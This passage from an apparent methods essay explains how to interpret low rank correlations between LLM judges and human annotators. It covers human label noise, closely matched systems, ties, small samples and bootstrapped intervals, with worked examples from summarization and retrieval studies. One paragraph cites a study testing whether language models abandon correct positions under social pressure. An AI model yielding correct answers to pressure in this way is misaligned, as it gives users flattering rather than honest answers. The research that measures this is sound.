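Supporters of LLM judges can accept much of this and still argue for using them, since the realistic alternative for many teams is no evaluation. Farzi and colleagues estimate that human assessment for a large TREC exercise easily costs tens of thousands of dollars, whereas the 60,000 verdicts in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* cost about $157.

Auto-Judge also partly addresses the worry about new systems. Researchers can submit a judge as a program, and the organisers can rerun it each year on new topics and new systems for which people have made new labels. The reruns will show any decline in the judge's agreement with people as systems change, but only where the new reference labels come from people. In the pilot's RAGTIME data, they mostly did not.

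Judges can also be more consistent than people. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed 25 verdicts per pair to reproduce the overall human preference reliably on 22 of the 23 pairs, while individual human votes needed 50 or more on eight pairs. Some of the variation in the votes reflects real differences in taste, not carelessness. For the other three judges, even 100 verdicts were not enough on 6, 8 and 16 of the pairs, because their preferences were too close to even or opposite to the human one. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* recommends collecting a small set of human labels, rather than more verdicts, to find out which judge agrees with people on the task at hand.

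## What a low correlation says about a metric

A low tau between a judge and human annotators shows that their rankings differ, but not why. The cause may be the judge, the human labels, the choice of systems or the size of the test. The table lists six possible causes, several of which can apply at once.

| Possible cause | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The judge makes errors | Have a new annotator label a sample of agreements and disagreements without seeing the earlier labels |
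| The human labels are noisy | Calculate tau between two independent sets of human labels |
| The systems are closely matched | Calculate tau separately for pairs with small and large gaps |
| There are few systems or topics | Resample both and see how much tau varies |
| Many scores are tied | Count the tied pairs and check the order of the untied ones |
| The judge measures something else | Have people apply the judge's definition and compare their ranking with the human reference |

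### Closely matched systems

In the five-system example, the judge's scores were 0.04 to 0.21 too high and tau was 0.8. Suppose the judge makes exactly the same errors on five systems that people score almost alike:

| System | Human score | Judge's error | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | +0.08 | 0.58 |
| B | 0.48 | +0.04 | 0.52 |
| C | 0.47 | +0.19 | 0.66 |
| D | 0.45 | +0.16 | 0.61 |
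| E | 0.44 | +0.21 | 0.65 |

Only three of the ten pairs keep their order (A–B, C–D and C–E), so tau is (3 − 7)/10 = −0.4. The judge is no worse than before, but the human scores now span 0.06 instead of 0.40. The judge's errors differ by at most 0.17 between systems, so they can only reverse pairs whose human scores are no more than 0.17 apart, which now includes every pair.

The human order is also less certain here. If each score is the share of supported claims in a random sample, people would need to label about 5,000 claims per system for the 0.02 gap between A and B to equal two standard errors.

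A study of entity alignment, the task of deciding whether records in two databases describe the same thing, had a similar result. For example, a record for the 2001 film *The Fast and the Furious* does not match one for the whole film series. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) had three LLM judges score how well the evidence justified a program's decisions. The two researchers also scored 102 pairs of records themselves, without seeing each other's scores.

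Over all pairs, Spearman's rho between judges and people was 0.860 to 0.920. When the prompt showed the program's decision, rho was 0.779 to 0.867 on the 52 non-matching pairs but only 0.228 to 0.412 on the 50 matching ones. The two researchers had given all the matching pairs high scores, averaging 9.8 out of 10, and they point out that so little spread lowers a rank correlation by itself. Another possible explanation is that the judges tend to defend whatever decision they see. Comparing the judges' average error in points on the two groups would help separate these explanations.

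The high overall values can overstate how well a judge ranks pairs within each group, because the non-matching pairs averaged 1.9, far below the matching ones. A judge that separated two equally large groups perfectly but ordered the pairs within each group at random would have a rho of about 0.75.

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, measured the effect of close scores by calculating tau only for pairs of systems whose automatic scores were close. On SummEval, a dataset of news summaries from 16 systems, the tau of BERTScore, which compares texts using a language model, was 0.77 over all pairs but 0.42 over the closest 20%. For ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, they used pairs with scores up to 0.5 points apart, because 0.5 was the average improvement reported in recent papers. Tau for these pairs was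 0.08 on SummEval and 0 on a second dataset, compared with 0.45 and 0.73 over all pairs.

The closest 20% of SummEval's pairs are only 24 pairs, so these values are uncertain, and people may not have ranked such similar systems reliably either. Still, reporting tau for several gap sizes, as Deutsch and colleagues recommend, is more useful than reporting a single value. *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range* (2020) supports the same explanation. It finds that agreement between automatic metrics depends on the width of the score range, not on whether the summaries are good or bad.

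### How human noise limits tau

Even a judge that made no errors would disagree with noisy human labels. To estimate by how much, suppose that each system has a true score and that its human score is the true score plus a random error. Reliability, $R$, is the share of the variance in human scores that comes from true differences:

$$R = \frac{\text{variance of true scores}}{\text{variance of true scores} + \text{variance of errors}}$$

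An error-free judge reports the true scores, whose correlation with the human scores is $r = \sqrt{R}$. If the true scores and the errors follow normal distributions, the probability that judge and humans order a random pair alike is $1/2 + \arcsin(r)/\pi$. Since tau is $2p - 1$,

$$\tau = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(r)$$

If the human labels have a reliability of 0.5, $r$ is 0.71 and tau is 0.5. The judge would appear to get a quarter of the pairs wrong, although all the errors are in the human labels.

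Averaging over $k$ topics makes the human scores more reliable:

$$R_k = \frac{kR}{1 + (k-1)R}$$

| Reliability on one topic | Highest expected tau on one topic | Highest expected tau over 36 topics |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.89 |

These limits assume that each system is equally good on every topic, that there are no ties, and that the human errors are independent of the true scores and of each other. If some systems' true quality varies by topic, an error-free judge will detect this, and the limit on a single topic will be higher than the table shows. If an assessor misreads one system's style on every topic, averaging won't remove the error, and the limit over 36 topics will be lower. A judge that shares the annotators' mistakes can exceed the limit.

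The model roughly reproduces the gap between per-topic and system-level tau in the 2024 nugget experiment, where per-topic tau was 0.490. It predicts a system-level tau of 0.89 over 36 topics if all the disagreement came from noise in the human scores, and 0.90 if the automatic scores were equally noisy. The actual value was 0.887. The two published values therefore aren't enough to tell which side caused the low per-topic agreement. A separate comparison, with a shared nugget list, showed that much of the disagreement came from the lists.

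Human rankings can also change with the choice of texts. When Deutsch and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 articles at random from their summarization data, tau between the human rankings from two draws was at most about 0.80 to 0.85. By the formula above, the expected tau for an error-free metric would then be only 0.86 to 0.89, so it would fall short of the customary threshold of 0.9.

### Comparing the judge with other people

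Two equally noisy annotators with reliability $R$ have a correlation of $R$ with each other, while an error-free judge has a correlation of $\sqrt{R}$ with either. At a reliability of 0.5, tau is 0.33 between the annotators and 0.5 between the judge and either annotator. Tau between annotators is therefore not an upper limit for a judge, and a judge that only matches it is about as noisy as one annotator.

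*Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) tests whether language models give up correct positions under pressure. Two human annotators had a kappa of 0.395 with each other, and the LLM judge had kappas of 0.405 to 0.469 with them on the same items. The paper attributes the low agreement to ambiguous labels near the boundary, not a systematic fault in the judge. This is plausible, since most disagreements involved partial capitulation, but the two annotators were compared on only 30 items, which is too few to show that the judge was as good as a person.

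When annotators agree closely, noise in their scores is unlikely to explain a low correlation. The nine annotators in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, and the reliability of their combined scores was 0.996. An error-free judge should reach a tau of about 0.96 with such scores, so human noise could explain only a small part of a large shortfall.

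*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compares three LLM judges with three human annotators on how comprehensively answers covered cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.41 among the judges but only 0.09 among the annotators. The judges' correlations with the average human score ranged from 0.16 to 0.33. The paper concludes that the judges follow a shared pattern of their own instead of human judgment.

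The LLM judges may well assess claim support accurately, but the human labels are too noisy to show it. If 0.09 is the reliability of one annotator, the average of three has a reliability of 0.23, and an error-free judge would be expected to have a correlation of only about 0.48 with that average. The best judge, GPT-5.5, reached about two thirds of that. Agreement among the judges doesn't show that they are accurate either, because they could be making the same mistakes.

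*Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports how well people agree on two summarization datasets, SummEval and DialSummEval, with three annotators each. Groundedness is how well the source supports the summary, and relevance is how well the summary selects the important content. The paper's jury method selects the LLM judges most likely to be reliable for each text and combines their scores. The table gives tau over individual summaries.

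| Dataset and criterion | Two annotators | One annotator and the average of all three | LLM jury and the same average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, groundedness | 0.748–0.807 | 0.735–0.893 | 0.576 |
| SummEval, relevance | 0.388–0.455 | 0.411–0.875 | 0.696 |
| DialSummEval, groundedness | 0.351–0.463 | 0.647–0.712 | 0.699 |
| DialSummEval, relevance | 0.344–0.564 | 0.622–0.758 | 0.639 |

Comparing an annotator with an average that includes that annotator's own scores makes the annotator look better. Suppose three annotators score independently at random, with equal spread. Each one's scores make up a third of the average, so each has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{3} = 0.58$ with it and a tau of about 0.39. The jury doesn't get this advantage because its scores aren't part of the average. A fair test would compare both the jury and the annotator with the average of the other two annotators.

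Li, Wang and colleagues write that the jury consistently outperforms the weaker annotators. The jury beats at least one annotator on three of the four rows, despite the unfair comparison, but is well below all three annotators on SummEval's groundedness scores.

By the model above, the agreement between annotators on DialSummEval would limit an error-free judge of groundedness to a tau of about 0.71 with the annotators' average score, and the jury reached 0.699. On SummEval the limit would be about 0.91, and the jury reached 0.576. These limits are rough because scores from 1 to 5 produce many ties. Even so, noise in the human scores could explain most of the gap between the jury's tau and 1 on DialSummEval, but little of it on SummEval.

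### Few systems or topics

With few systems, tau can be high or low by chance. If two rankings of $n$ systems are unrelated and have no ties, tau averages zero and its variance is

$$\operatorname{var}(\tau) = \frac{2(2n+5)}{9n(n-1)}$$

If a judge's ranking of systems is unrelated to the human ranking, tau has a standard deviation of 0.41 for 5 systems and 0.10 for 45. Five systems can be ranked in 120 ways, and five of those give a tau of 0.8 or more against the human ranking, so an unrelated judge would score that high 4% of the time. It would score −0.4 or less 24% of the time.

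*On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics* (2019) gives examples from machine translation. BLEU, a metric that counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, had a tau of 1 with human scores for Czech–English. But there were only four systems, and an unrelated metric would order them perfectly by chance one time in 24. For German–English, with 11 systems, Pearson's $r$ was 0.923 but tau was only 0.564, with 12 of the 55 pairs in the wrong order. A high $r$ with a much lower tau often means that the metric correctly orders systems whose scores are far apart but misorders those with similar scores. A plot of the scores would show whether that happened here.

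The variance formula helps only to decide whether tau differs from zero. To find out how precise a tau of 0.7 is, researchers can use bootstrapping, which treats the existing data as a stand-in for all the data they might have collected. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, describe a version that resamples both systems and input texts. For a question-answering test, the inputs are topics:

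1. Draw as many systems as the test had, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw the same number of topics as the test had in the same way.
3. Take the human and judge scores for the drawn systems on the drawn topics, and calculate tau.
4. Repeat many times, for instance 1,000. The middle 95% of the values form the interval.

A system drawn twice ties with itself in both rankings. These ties would make tau-a too low, so researchers should use tau-b here. With five systems, about a fifth of all pairs would be such ties.

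A confidence interval from resampling only the topics shows how much tau might change if the same systems answered new questions. It is usually too narrow for people who want to use the judge on new systems. Deutsch and colleagues tested this by splitting three datasets in half, calculating a 95% interval on one half and checking whether it contained the correlation on the other. At system level, it did 58% to 70% of the time when they resampled only the inputs, 76% to 81% when they resampled only the systems, and 82% to 98% when they resampled both.

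The resulting intervals can be very wide. For ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs, the interval for system-level tau on SummEval ran from −0.09 to 0.84. Deutsch and colleagues calculated that ROUGE-2 could be ordering from 9% to 54% of system pairs wrongly. On an older dataset with 58 systems, the interval was narrower, from 0.49 to 0.74. Studies that rank five or ten systems and report a single tau should therefore carry little weight.

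Overlapping intervals don't prove that two judges are equally good, because both tau values depend on the same human scores. A permutation test compares the judges directly. It randomly swaps their scores on individual answers many times and counts how often the resulting difference in tau exceeds the observed difference. To see whether such tests detect real differences, Deutsch and colleagues compared ROUGE-1 with a weakened version that used only some of each summary's words. The permutation test detected the difference more often than bootstrapping, while Williams' test, the usual choice in machine translation, almost never detected it.

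An easy improvement is to run the judge on every available topic, not only those that people labelled. In their 2022 paper, Deutsch and colleagues scored systems on all 11,490 test articles instead of the 100 with human scores, which made the intervals for tau 51% narrower on one dataset and 16% narrower on the other. The human rankings were still noisy, which only more or better human labels can fix.

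### Ties, judge errors and different criteria

Ties in the human scores also limit tau. If people tie a share $s$ of the pairs and the judge ties none, a judge that orders all the other pairs correctly has a tau-b of

$$\tau_b = \sqrt{1 - s}$$

If half the pairs are tied in the human annotations and none are tied in the judge's scores, Kendall's tau-b is 0.71 even when the judge orders every untied pair correctly. To check whether ties explain a low value, researchers can report the share of untied pairs that the judge orders correctly, which would be 100% here.

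Ties in the judge's scores can have a similar effect. Li, Wang and colleagues adjusted each judge's scores to match human scores more closely. On one dataset, the adjustment changed many of Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores from 5 to 4, and its tau for completeness fell from 0.62 to 0.54. The drop presumably came from new ties, because the adjustment can merge neighbouring scores but never reverse their order.

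Judge error is the most likely explanation for a low correlation when people agree with each other, the systems are well separated and the interval is narrow. Breaking the results down by type of answer can help locate the error. In the same study, judges agreed less with people on groundedness when answers were longer. Part of this shared decline came from the answers themselves, because long ones more often had the middle score, which is hard to distinguish from the top one. But Gemini 2.0 Flash's agreement with people fell much more than that of two other judges on the same long answers because it gave too many of them the top score, which points to an error specific to that judge.

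A judge can also apply its own criterion correctly and still disagree with people who used a different one. For example, Martin and colleagues collected overall quality ratings for video-based articles, and even human support scores hardly agreed with them. A low tau between a support judge and these ratings would therefore not have shown that the judge was making mistakes.

### What a given tau allows

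System-level tau is the right figure for a rough ranking of systems that differ widely. Even a tau of 0.5, which means a quarter of the pairs are in the wrong order, can be enough to separate strong systems from weak ones if the errors are mostly between systems of similar quality. In Deutsch and colleagues' summarization data, most of ROUGE's correlation came from pairs 5 to 10 points apart, which it usually ordered correctly. A team can accept a judge for this purpose if its tau is close to what independent human labels achieve and the lower end of its confidence interval is still acceptable.

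Choosing between two close systems requires a high tau among close systems, which a high overall tau doesn't guarantee. UMBRELA's tau, for example, was 0.89 overall but 0.51 among the top 20 search systems. Clarke and Dietz add that the system UMBRELA ranked first came fifth under human labels, and the system humans ranked first came sixth under UMBRELA's, although some of this may be chance because so few queries were labelled. *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) found the same weakness in five years of data from another TREC track. Tau was competitive with earlier results, but measures that give more weight to the top of the ranking were much lower. For a close decision, it's better to have people label both systems' answers to the same questions.

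System-level tau also gives little evidence of whether one answer is good, and even a high per-topic tau would only show that the judge orders answers correctly. To find the unsupported claims or missing facts in one answer, a team needs a judge whose individual labels agree with people's. *Judging the Judges* (2025), which compares many LLM relevance judges, finds that judges with better label agreement usually have a higher tau, but that some with weak label agreement still rank systems moderately well.

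No value of tau, not even 1, justifies reporting a judge's scores as the true share of supported claims. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) notes that earlier studies typically found a tau above 0.85 between human and LLM relevance judgments, although the LLMs often gave higher grades on average. An absolute rate requires estimates of $h$ and $f$, the shares of supported and unsupported claims that the judge accepts. Solving the earlier formula for a system's expected score, $s = f + (h - f)p$, gives the true share of supported claims:

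$$p = \frac{s - f}{h - f}$$

Suppose a judge accepts 70% of a system's claims, and it accepts 90% of the supported ones ($h = 0.9$). If it accepts 30% of the unsupported ones ($f = 0.3$), the true share of supported claims is 67%, but if $f$ is 0.5, the true share is 50%. The judge's error rates may differ on other systems, so people have to label some of this system's claims to estimate $h$ and $f$, including enough unsupported ones.
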